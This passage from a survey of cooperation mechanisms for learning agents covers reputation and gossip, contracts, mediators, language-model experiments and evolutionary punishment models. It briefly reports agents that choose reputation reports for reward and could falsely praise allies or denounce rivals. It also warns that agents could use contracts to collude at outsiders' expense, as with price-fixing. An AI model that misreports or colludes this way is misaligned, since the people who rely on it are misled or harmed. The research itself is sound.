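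A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose everyone in a large group watches every meeting and judges it by stern judging, but each observer independently makes a mistake in 1% of judgements. All agents cooperate with partners they consider good and defect on the rest. Under stern judging, an observer approves of an agent if it treated its partner as the observer would have done. Two observers who disagree about the partner will therefore disagree about the agent as well, unless one of them makes a mistake. If they disagree about a share x of agents and make mistakes with probability e, the share after the next round is

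x + (1 − 2x)·2e(1 − e).

This rises towards one half for any error rate above zero and below one. The table starts from full agreement.

| Rounds of judgement | Agents on whom two observers disagree | Choices to cooperate in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 99% |
| 10 | 17% | 84% |
| 50 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 49% | 51% |

With a public record and the same error rate, cooperation would stay at 99%. The rule also makes a large difference. Under simple standing, private opinions still allow about 98% cooperation in this model, because nobody condemns an act of cooperation and so most disagreements disappear. But the model keeps the agents' behaviour fixed, and agents that can change their strategies may abandon a rule that sustains cooperation in the model. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023)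 cites an evolutionary simulation in which the leading eight failed to sustain cooperation when judgements were private and noisy.

Gossip can keep opinions aligned without a central record. Under stern judging, if the group discusses a random tenth of its members after each round and adopts one member's opinion of each member discussed, disagreement levels off at about 13% and cooperation at 86%. If the group discusses half of its members, cooperation settles at 97%.

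In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) tested how far gossip needs to travel among learning agents. Each agent forms opinions of those it sees and averages them with the opinions of everyone within a certain distance. In the running game, with 15 agents in randomly drawn groups of five, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds however far opinions spread, but consistently defected without reputations. However, Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, to its reward. Moving from the worst reputation to the best therefore raised an agent's reward by 2 a round, twice the gain from defecting. This incentive could have produced cooperation even if no agent ever responded to its partners' reputations.

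How far opinions spread mattered more in Harvest, where agents see only their surroundings. Average returns were above 110 with reputations and about 50 without. When opinions reached everyone, the ten agents collected the most apples and aimed their beams most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but they shared the apples less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole group turned against an agent with a bad reputation, which left it little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gain without the loss of equality, while purely private opinions gave results that varied a lot between runs. Even in the private version, the reputation in each agent's reward was an average of everyone's opinions, so something had to collect them.

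Wu and Silva also assumed that agents share their opinions truthfully. Lin and colleagues' agent had no incentive to do so, because it chose its reports for the reward they brought. This led it to raise the reputation of a partner that cooperated more when others spoke well of it. Agents that choose reports this way could also praise an ally that defects or denounce a rival.

False accusations weaken the incentive to cooperate because they make a cooperator's prospects more like a defector's. Suppose records show only the last act, and a share w of later partners wrongly believe that a cooperator defected. Cooperating with a good partner then pays only if

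d(q − w) ≥ 1/2.

With d = 0.8 and a record that exposes defectors to 90% of partners (q = 0.9), cooperation survives as long as false accusations reach no more than 27.5%. False praise harms cooperation by lowering q, and so does letting an agent with a bad record start again under a new name. The keeper of a public record can check reports and identities, but if the keeper is careless or takes bribes, the whole group acts on the same false entry. A lie spread through gossip reaches fewer agents at first, but there is no keeper to correct it.

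## Contracts and mediators, tested against repetition and reputation

Unlike reputation, a binding agreement made before play doesn't depend on what later partners know or do. Agents can sign a contract, an enforced agreement that transfers payoff between them according to their actions. They can also delegate to a mediator, a third party that chooses their actions by a plan they know in advance. In both cases, the agents decide whether to take part, but someone else must carry out the agreement.

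### A payment for defecting alone

If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice in the running game, but a smaller payment can be enough. The table shows an agent's payoff when the payment is θ.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | θ |
| Agent defects | 3 − θ | 1 |

If θ is above 1, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. If one agent defects by mistake, its partner receives the payment, so their combined payoff falls only by the 1 that cooperating would have added.

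The contract takes effect only if both agents sign, in which case each gets 2. If either refuses, both defect and each gets 1. Unlike a unilateral promise, the contract does not let one agent change the other's incentives alone.

Suppose a contract in a public goods game with n agents requires any agent that keeps its unit to pay θ, which the others share equally. Contributing becomes the better choice if θ is above 1 − r/n. For a hundred agents with r = 1.5, this threshold is 0.985, nearly the whole unit. But unlike an income tax, a contract can apply only to withheld contributions, provided the enforcer can see who contributed.

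### One proposer, and a veto for everyone

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, turned this idea into an extra stage that a designer can add to any game, including one with many steps. Their first example is the running game with 3 subtracted from every payoff and θ set at 1.5. The general procedure works as follows:

1. One agent proposes a contract. It specifies payments between the agents for every state of the game and every combination of actions, and it can include a payment on signing. The payments always add up to zero.
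2. Every agent accepts or rejects the contract. A single rejection cancels it, and the agents play the original game.
3. If all accept, they play with the payments added to their rewards. Each can still take any action, so nobody can break the contract. An agent that defects simply pays.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, the agents maximise welfare in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing its behaviour from any point in the game onwards, even a point that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent in Cleanup threatening never to clean under any contract when it would gain by cleaning once a contract was in force.

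The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents accept only if they get at least what they would earn without a contract, and the proposer can keep the rest. The most it can get is therefore

W − Σⱼ Vⱼ,

where W is the highest welfare the group can reach and the sum covers what each of the others would earn after a rejection. To get this much, the proposer needs the group to reach W. It offers a contract that makes any agent that departs from the best joint behaviour pay as much as it could earn in the whole game, and it charges the others for signing.

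In the running game, the proposer can get 3 of the total payoff of 4 from mutual cooperation. Its partner earns 2, pays 1 to sign and ends up with 1, the same as under mutual defection. The split becomes more unequal in larger groups. In a public goods game with six agents and r = 3, full cooperation yields 18, of which the proposer can keep 13 while the other five get 1 each. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this inequality hardly matters for a fleet of robots with a common purpose but is clearly unfair in other settings. A designer could limit the payments, though this might reduce welfare.

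The theorem requires a single proposer and agents that observe the full state of the game. If several agents can make proposals, one may choose a wasteful contract now to improve what it would get by rejecting the next offer. The proof also assumes that agents accept any contract that benefits them. But they all respond at once, and an agent that expects another to reject the contract loses nothing by rejecting it too, so a group could get stuck rejecting every contract.

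The enforcer normally has to see everyone's actions. If every deviation leads to a recognisably different state, it only has to compare the state before and after each step.

### Learning what to offer

Agents that learn under this procedure must learn both how to play under a contract and which contracts to offer or accept. Early in training they play badly under every contract, so a proposer may give up on a good one. Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), separates the two tasks. For the first nine-tenths of training, it puts randomly chosen contracts in force, and the agents learn how to play under each one and what it is worth to them. It then freezes how they play and trains only how they propose contracts and respond to proposals. To help the proposer explore during this phase, it counts the responses of only two randomly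 chosen agents at a time.

The researchers tested contracts in five worlds with two, four and eight agents. The contracts were much simpler than the theorem allows. In each world, the agents had to agree on a single number, the price in the last column.

| World | What the contract puts a price on | Allowed price |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting: the defector pays the others | 0 to n |
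| Public goods game | Each unit withheld: the agent pays the others | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby: the eater pays the others | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | Each piece of waste removed: the others pay the cleaner | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | Distance that cars stay behind an ambulance: the ambulance pays them | 0 to 100 |

With two agents, the prisoner's dilemma in these tests is the running example. With n agents, where n is more than two, each gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, cooperators get 0 and defectors get n + 1. Even under the largest penalty for defecting, an agent in this larger game does better by defecting if some of the others cooperate and some don't, so the contract makes full cooperation an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. The agents still reached full cooperation in groups of all three sizes.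 Independent learners did far worse, as did agents that could only give one another gifts.

In Cleanup, ordinary PPO with a contract stage came close to the best possible result with two agents but performed poorly with four and eight. MOCA outperformed independent learners, gifting agents and even a single controller that chose every agent's actions. No contract can beat perfect coordination, so the controller must have learned badly. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute its poor learning to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

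Other methods did better than MOCA in some settings. In Harvest with two agents, independent learners did best because the field was so wide that they hardly competed. In the public goods game, MOCA did worse than ordinary PPO with contracts. Good behaviour is easy to learn in that game, so early experience with a contract may already indicate its value.

The researchers built much of the solution into the contracts. They decided that agents should pay for eating isolated apples and be paid for removing waste, and left the agents to find the price. They also disabled the beam in Harvest and described each agent's surroundings with a few chosen facts, such as the position of the nearest apple. These experiments are good evidence that self-interested learners can agree on a price and respond to it. They are weaker evidence that this would work where nobody knows which actions to price, and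 Christoffersen and colleagues name the design of contract terms as the main obstacle to larger applications.

### Letting a mediator choose

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, without transferring payoffs between agents. Each agent can still choose its own action instead. In the running example, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows the payoffs with this mediator.

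| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than defecting if the partner also delegates. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the agent's behalf, so the agent does as well as if it had defected itself.

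However, the incentive to delegate is weak when few others do. If agents choose only between defecting and delegating, an agent's payoff rises with its probability of delegating at a rate equal to its partner's probability of delegating. Two agents that start with a probability of 0.5 and learn with a step size of 0.01 reach a probability of 1 after 70 steps. If they start at 0.05, they need about 300. Under a contract with θ = 1.5, an agent's payoff rises with its probability of cooperating at a rate of 0.5, whatever its partner does. Agents then learn to always cooperate in 100 steps if they start at 0.5, and in 190 if they start at 0.05.

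Whether agents learn to delegate can depend on what the mediator does when only one of them delegates. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) compares two mediators in Cleanup, where agents chose at the start of each episode whether to delegate the rest of it. Both mediators used a cooperative policy if both agents delegated. If only one did, the "Pareto" mediator let both play as they would have without it, while the "punishing" mediator tried to minimise the other agent's reward. Agents learned to delegate every time to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing one. Early in training, an agent that delegated usually did so alone, and punishing its partner left both with little reward. This problem does not appear in the running game, where defecting is both the harshest response to a partner and the best one for the agent itself.

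### Mediators that learn their plan

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents, since nobody can write down the best plan for a complex game in advance. The mediator takes as input which agents have delegated and what they observe. In the simplest version, it learns to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated. This was enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where agents delegated in about 96% of rounds and the mediator almost always cooperated when both delegated.

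With three agents, the mediator was not enough to get all of them to cooperate. Suppose each agent can contribute 1 to a pot that the game doubles and shares equally. If two agents delegate, the mediator contributes for both, and each gains 1/3. The third agent contributes nothing and gains 4/3. It would gain only 1 if it also delegated, so it stays out.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by delegating. In the three-agent game, the mediator can satisfy both by contributing with probability 0.75 when exactly two agents delegate. The third agent then gains 1, the same as it would by delegating, while the other two gain 0.25 each. The trained mediator came close, contributing with probability 0.77.

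To learn such a plan, the mediator uses a weighted sum of rewards when it chooses for agent i:

Σ_(j in C) rⱼ + λᵢrᵢ − Σ_(j not in C) μⱼrⱼ.

Here C is the set of agents that delegated. The weight λᵢ grows while agent i would do better by not delegating, which makes the mediator give more weight to that agent's reward. The weight μⱼ grows while outsider j does better than it would by delegating, which gives the mediator less incentive to benefit j. Setting the weights requires estimating what each agent would have earned had it decided differently, which the mediator can do only because it has access to every agent's observations and rewards during training.

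The table shows average rewards in the public goods game on a scale where full contribution gives 1.

| Agents | Multiplier | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

In both larger groups, each contribution returns 0.2 to every agent, so agents who delegate gain nothing unless at least six do so. This may explain why the unconstrained mediator failed almost completely in these groups.

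The first constraint matters when maximising the total payoff would sacrifice one agent. Ivanov and colleagues add a third action for the second agent to the running game, which gives the first agent 5 and the second nothing. An unconstrained mediator chose this action because its total of 5 exceeds the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the second agent stopped delegating. With the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. The second agent then expected 1.2, slightly more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, and both agents nearly always delegated. As with a contract's proposer, the design does not guarantee the weaker party much more than it could get by refusing.

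Longer commitments make the constraints easier to satisfy, because agents can accept a loss in one round for a gain in another. In a two-round game, mutual cooperation gave one agent −1 in the first round and 2 in the second, compared with 0 in each for mutual defection. That agent delegated the first round 1% of the time when it could decide before every round, and 99% of the time when it had to decide once for both. In a ten-round public goods game with three agents, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 of the possible reward when agents decided every round and 0.99 when they decided once at the start. However, agents that cannot leave have to trust the mediator for longer.

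Ivanov and colleagues kept the games small enough to calculate the best outcome and did not compare the mediator with other methods. Their results show that a mediator can learn to keep agents willing to delegate, but not whether it could also discover how to cooperate in a world like Cleanup.

### Which part is voluntary

An agent can refuse a contract or a mediator, but not a planner's tax. Contracts and mediators both need a central body that the agents can't overrule afterwards, though the powers that body needs are different for each, as the table shows.

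| | Contract | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| What agents decide | Whether to sign, and every action afterwards | Whether to delegate |
| What the central body must know | What each party did | Who has delegated, and what the plan requires it to observe |
| What the central body must control | The parties' payoffs | The delegating agents' actions |
| How it affects the payoffs of the game | Payments can redistribute them | It leaves them unchanged |

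A mediator is useful when agents cannot pay one another, but an owner may hesitate to let an outsider operate its agent. The mediator must also prevent an agent from pretending to delegate and then defecting. Ivanov and colleagues solve this by having the mediator carry out the actions itself, and mention cryptography as a possible substitute. A contract leaves each agent in control of its actions, but exposes the agent's owner to payments based on the enforcer's observations, which could be mistaken.

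### Four kinds of mechanism in one test

Trained agents usually have to be built for one mechanism, which makes it hard to compare mechanisms such as contracts and reputation. Tewolde and colleagues used language models because the same model can play under any mechanism when given its rules. They tested six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

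The models played four social dilemmas. Two were the running prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game with r = 1.5. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise the seller who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each does best by naming one less than the other, which drives both down to 2. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests more and the second shares, and both get 4 if the first does not invest more and the second does not share.

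Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners. With first-order reputation, they saw what a partner had done in its last three rounds. With higher-order reputation, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, which can help distinguish a defector from an agent that refused to help a defector.

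For mediators and contracts, the models had to write the terms themselves:

1. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract. A mediator's plan named one action for each possible number of delegating players. A contract named a whole number for each action, which a player taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them.
2. Each model approved as many of the proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and chance broke ties.
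3. If the winner was a contract, each model decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if all of them signed.
4. The models played the game under the winning mediator or contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition or higher-order reputation. Repetition and higher-order reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. For first-order reputation, and for versions that show only recent rounds, they prove the weaker result that the players can reach these payoffs in a Nash equilibrium.

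The proof uses the same threat each time. Everyone cooperates as agreed, and if anyone deviates, the players return to the bad equilibrium. In the repeated version of the running example, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If the chance is 80%, the defector gains 1 and loses an average of 4 in total over later rounds. With mediation, the players propose, approve and accept only the mediator that cooperates if everyone delegates. With contracts, they propose, approve and accept only a contract that pays each cooperator enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

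### What the models achieved

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
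| First-order reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. With one, the models' written reasoning most often referred to their own payoff and equilibrium play, and hardly ever to fairness or social norms. They seem to have cooperated mainly because cooperating raised their own payoff.

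Nearly all the gap between contracts and mediators comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms did about equally well, and repetition beat both in the trust game. The average is therefore weak evidence that contracts are better than mediators in general.

### Why the same guarantee gave different results

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but there is also a bad one in which every agent defects and rejects every contract, since no agent gains by deviating alone. The results therefore depend on how easily the models coordinate on the good equilibrium.

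Contracts and mediators help because they put the agreement in writing, so only one player has to think of a good proposal and the others only have to recognise it. Under repetition, by contrast, each player has to guess whether the others intend to cooperate and how they would respond to a defection. In most combinations of game and mechanism, the players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time.

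Once a good contract is in force, cooperating can be a player's best choice whatever the others do, while delegating to a mediator is worthwhile only if others delegate too. The models' proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. With a mediator in the public goods game, all three players must delegate for delegating to be worthwhile. If only two delegate and contribute, each gets back 1.5 · 2/3 = 1, exactly what it would have had by keeping its unit.

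GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often declined to delegate, even to well-designed mediators. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The models signed the winning contract much more consistently. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the difference between the two mechanisms to this gap in consistency, and their explanation is consistent with the difference being largest in the only three-player game.

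Reputation demands the most of players, because they must interpret a stranger's record and hope that later partners will interpret theirs the same way. Except for the two Gemini configurations, the models free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of their opening moves in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Cooperating therefore did not earn a player more cooperation, and a few early defections could lead to defection in many later meetings.

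Higher-order reputation gives the models more information and has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but it produced less cooperation than first-order reputation, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. In additional runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff under first-order reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The incentive to protect a good record grows with that chance, so the models can't have been responding to the incentive alone. Cooperation under repetition hardly changed with the chance of another round or the length of the history.

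### Selecting the models that earn more

The first five columns of results weight all six models equally. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran a thousand steps, as if users gradually switched to whichever model earned more.

This selection raised cooperation to almost 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but reduced it further without a mechanism. Cooperation rose because a few models that cooperated well with one another took over and the rest became rare, not because any model learned. Under mediation, GPT-4o would still have scored only 0.25 against the final population. Calculating the effect of selection requires a table of what each model earns against each combination of others. There is no such table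 for reputation, because a model's payoff depends on the whole sequence of partners it meets. We therefore don't know how selection would affect cooperation under reputation.

Models that do well early can also fall behind under selection. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B was second-best in the mixed population but second-worst at the end, after the models it had profited from became less common. Contracts allow such profits because their payments can far exceed what cooperation requires. Averaged over the four games, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have kept if nobody had contributed, though this figure varied widely between runs. A contract can therefore raise the group's payoff while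 leaving a careless signatory worse off than it would have been without one.

### How far the ranking carries

The ranking may not even hold for other small games. Tewolde and colleagues also tried a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with first-order reputation, which was one of the worst mechanisms in the main test but the best here. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in particular did badly with contracts, perhaps because contracts complicated a simple problem for them.

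Each combination of models, game and mechanism had only three runs, and the researchers rely on averages over many combinations. The models date from 2024 and 2025. More importantly, enforcement was perfect and free. The program made every payment, carried out every mediator's plan and recorded every action correctly. Contracts and mediators depend most on an enforcer, so a fallible or expensive one could reduce their lead over repetition, which needs none. The test also did not include peer punishment or a planner that could add payoff from outside.

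Finally, the scores count only the players' own payoffs. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is price-fixing from their customers' point of view. None of the contracts or mediators in these experiments gave outsiders a vote, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may use the same mechanisms to collude at outsiders' expense.

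## Peer and institutional incentives in evolving populations

When Tewolde and colleagues let the language models that earned more spread, only each model's share of the population changed. Evolutionary game theorists study social dilemmas in a similar way. They give each agent a fixed strategy, such as always defecting, or cooperating and punishing defectors, and assume that agents copy strategies that earn more. They can then ask whether agents that give up some of their payoff to enforce cooperation survive alongside agents that leave enforcement to others, and whether an institution helps the enforcers or replaces them.

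### Copying strategies that earn more

In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates in the running game and agents meet at random. Cooperators earn 2x, defectors earn 1 + 2x and the average is 1 + x, so

dx/dt = x(2x − (1 + x)) = −x(1 − x).

The share of cooperators, x, falls from any starting point below 100%. If it starts at 99%, it reaches 1% after about 9 units of time. An institution that pays b for cooperating changes the growth rate of x to (b − 1)x(1 − x), so cooperation spreads only if b exceeds 1, the same threshold as for independent learners. The factor x(1 − x), which is new here, makes change slow while either strategy is rare, and a strategy that nobody uses can return only if some agent tries it without copying.

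Peer punishers cooperate and also pay 1 to impose a fine of 3 on each defector they meet. If they replace the cooperators and make up a share z of the population, they earn 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1, and defectors earn 1 − z. Punishers do better only if they make up more than half of the population, so a few punishers among defectors die out. In a population of punishers, agents that cooperate without punishing do just as well while nobody defects, and can become common by chance. Defectors can then return.

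### Paying before or after the offence

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of paying for punishment. Peer punishers pay after the game, and only if somebody has defected. Pool punishers pay into a fund before the game, much like paying for a police force, and the fund fines offenders in proportion to the number of agents that paid in.

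The model is a public goods game in which contributors get no share of their own contribution and agents can stay out for a fixed payoff. In the main simulations, groups had up to five members, each contribution was 1 and was multiplied by r = 3, and staying out earned 1. Paying into the punishment fund cost 0.7, as did each fine a peer punisher imposed, and each punisher added 0.7 to an offender's fine.

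With these numbers, each agent gets 0 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone contributes. Each agent in a group of peer punishers also gets 2, because there is nobody to punish. Each agent in a group of pool punishers gets only 1.3, because the fund uses up 35% of the gain from cooperation in every round, even if nobody defects.

The advantage of paying in advance is that everyone can see who hasn't paid. The table shows what an agent earns in a group with four pool punishers.

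| The agent's strategy | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines contributors that didn't pay in |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but doesn't pay into the fund | 2 | −0.8 |
| Defects | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a punishment fund fines only defectors, agents do best by cooperating and letting others pay for the fund. The fund then disappears and defection returns. Fining these second-order free-riders as well makes paying into the fund the best choice. Peer punishers cannot do the same, because when everyone cooperates, nobody can tell an agent that would punish defectors from one that never would.

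Sigmund and colleagues calculated how often each strategy dominates in the long run if agents always copy a better earner and rarely try anything new. The table shows the results of their formulas for a population of 92.

| Punishers available | Second-order free-riders fined? | Defect | Stay out | Contribute only | Peer punishers | Pool punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | No | 29% | 29% | 29% | – | 14% |
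| Pool | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Peer | Either | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% | – |
| Both | No | 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% | 0.3% |
| Both | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Peer punishers are not completely stable, because contributors that never punish can still replace them by chance, though less often in larger populations. Defectors then replace the contributors, and agents start to stay out before peer punishment returns. Pool punishers that fine second-order free-riders are never replaced in this limiting case, but this stability comes with lower payoffs. By the payoffs above, agents average about 1.3 a round in the population dominated by pool punishers, compared with about 1.9 in the one dominated by peer punishers.

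The stability of a punishment fund matters more when agents explore often. In Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, an exploration rate of about 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation when second-order free-riders were not fined. Pool punishers that fined them survived at much higher exploration rates.

All these results depend on agents being free to stay out. When defectors are common, staying out earns more than playing. Once most agents stay out, two contributors or two punishers that happen to meet earn more than everyone else, which gives punishers repeated chances to become common. If everyone has to play, the population ends up defecting under either kind of punishment. Software agents that their owners have assigned to a shared task may not be able to stay out.

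Sigmund and colleagues also left out agents that punish contributors, and did not specify how agents set up the fund or who supervises it.

### A fund that needs enough members

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) removes the option to stay out and makes the fund more realistic. Fines are fixed instead of growing with the number of funders. The institution exists only if enough agents fund it, and they split the cost, so each pays less when more contribute.

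Suppose contributing costs 1 and the institution needs half of a very large group to pay 0.7 each. If everybody pays, the cost falls to 0.35 each. A population of funders is then stable if the fine for contributing without funding exceeds 0.35 and the fine for defecting exceeds 1.35, the cost of contributing and funding together. Without cost sharing, the two thresholds would be 0.7 and 1.7.

Now set the fines at 1 and 2. All agents benefit equally from the public good, so only their costs and fines matter.

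| | Total cost if fewer than half fund the institution | Total cost if more than half fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and funds | 1.7 | Between 1.35 and 1.7 |
| Contributes only | 1 | 2 |
| Defects | 0 | 2 |

Above one half, funders do best and spread to the whole population. Below one half, they pay for an institution that doesn't yet exist, and defectors take over. If the fine for contributing without funding were only 0.3, free-riding on the funders would earn more than funding even above one half, and the institution would lose its support.

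Ishikawa and Fontanari show how an institution can last without an exit option. But in their model, a population in which everyone defects is stable whatever the fines, so somebody still has to recruit enough funders at the start.

### Adding an outside institution to peer incentives

In both models, punishers compete with agents that contribute but do not punish. Neither model includes agents that reward cooperators, or an outside institution that could support one kind of enforcer against another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) adds both. Its four strategies are plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders, and the last two also cooperate. After each game, a punisher gives up ε of its own payoff to reduce a defector's by δ, and a rewarder gives up ε to increase the payoff of a cooperator of any kind by δ. The table gives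 each row strategy's payoff, using the payoffs of the running game.

| | Plain cooperator | Defector | Punisher | Rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 + δ |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 3 − δ | 3 |
| Punisher | 2 | −ε | 2 | 2 + δ |
| Rewarder | 2 − ε | 0 | 2 − ε | 2 − ε + δ |

The institution chooses an amount θ for each strategy and adds it to every payoff in that strategy's row of the payoff matrix. The amount is positive for a reward and negative for a fine. Either way, the institution spends the absolute value of θ on each agent it targets.

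In a well-mixed population, any agent is equally likely to meet any other. If a share y of agents defects, a punisher earns εy less than a plain cooperator and a rewarder earns ε(1 − y) less. Punishers therefore lose almost nothing once cooperation is common, while rewarders lose the most.

This difference affects when a subsidy gives enforcers an advantage over plain cooperators. If ε is 1 and the institution gives enforcers 1/12, punishers earn more than plain cooperators once defectors fall below 8.3% of the population, whereas rewarders do so only while cooperators of all kinds are below 8.3%. In the replicator simulations, which used incentives of this size, rewarding punishers made a population of punishers stable, though a population of defectors also remained stable. Rewarding only the rewarders generally did not promote cooperation.

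A much larger reward of 1 for plain cooperators drew most populations towards cooperation but did not make it stable. The running game suggests that this is because a bonus of 1 gives cooperators and defectors the same payoff, so nothing pushes a population back to cooperation after defectors appear.

### Results on a lattice

Agents that meet the same neighbours repeatedly can form clusters of cooperators. To include this effect, the researchers placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played its four neighbours and tended to copy those that scored higher. In each game, both agents scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. The institution's rewards and fines were 1 per game.

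| Target | Cooperation if the institution rewards it | Cooperation if the institution fines it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | About the same as without an institution | Not tested |
| Defectors | Not tested | Highest of the fining policies |
| Punishers | Among the highest | Close to zero |
| Rewarders | Lower than with rewards for punishers | Somewhat lower than without an institution |
| Punishers and rewarders | Highest of the rewarding policies | Close to zero |

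Peer punishment contributed more to cooperation than peer reward, and fining punishers reduced cooperation more than fining rewarders. When the institution fined defectors and one kind of enforcer, about twice as much cooperation survived if it fined the rewarders rather than the punishers. When it fined both kinds, only cooperators who neither punished nor rewarded were left to compete with defectors, and the defectors took over. An institution that fines private enforcers can therefore produce less cooperation than if it had done nothing.

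Rewards for plain cooperators probably fail because they also go to second-order free-riders. At a peer cost of 0.6, adding plain cooperators to the list of rewarded strategies consistently lowered cooperation.

But these policies often had little effect. With ε at 0.6, cooperation died out under every policy when δ was 0.4 or 1. The policies' results differed only when δ was 3, so that each unit of payoff an enforcer gave up changed its target's payoff by 5 units. Even then, under fines for defectors, the share of agents with a cooperative strategy fell from three-quarters to less than a quarter. Defectors survived in every outcome. The evidence for the ranking of the policies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any of them solves the dilemma on a lattice.

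### More cooperation, less welfare

Peer punishment raised cooperation the most, but peer reward was better for welfare, which this study defines as total payoff minus the institution's spending. At ε = 0.6 and δ = 3, each act of punishment lowers total payoff by 3.6, while each act of reward raises it by 2.4. Rewarding the agents that gave peer incentives improved both cooperation and welfare. Rewarding punishers and rewarders together produced the most cooperation. For welfare, the researchers recommend targeting rewarders where the budget allows.

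This advantage depends on the recipient gaining more from a reward than the giver loses. Under the payoff matrix, two rewarders earn 4.4 each at these values, compared with 2 each for two plain cooperators, because each rewarder loses 0.6 and receives 3. If agents could only transfer payoff, as they do with money, δ would equal ε and rewards would add nothing to welfare directly, so the model does not fit monetary rewards. It may fit help that takes little effort to give.

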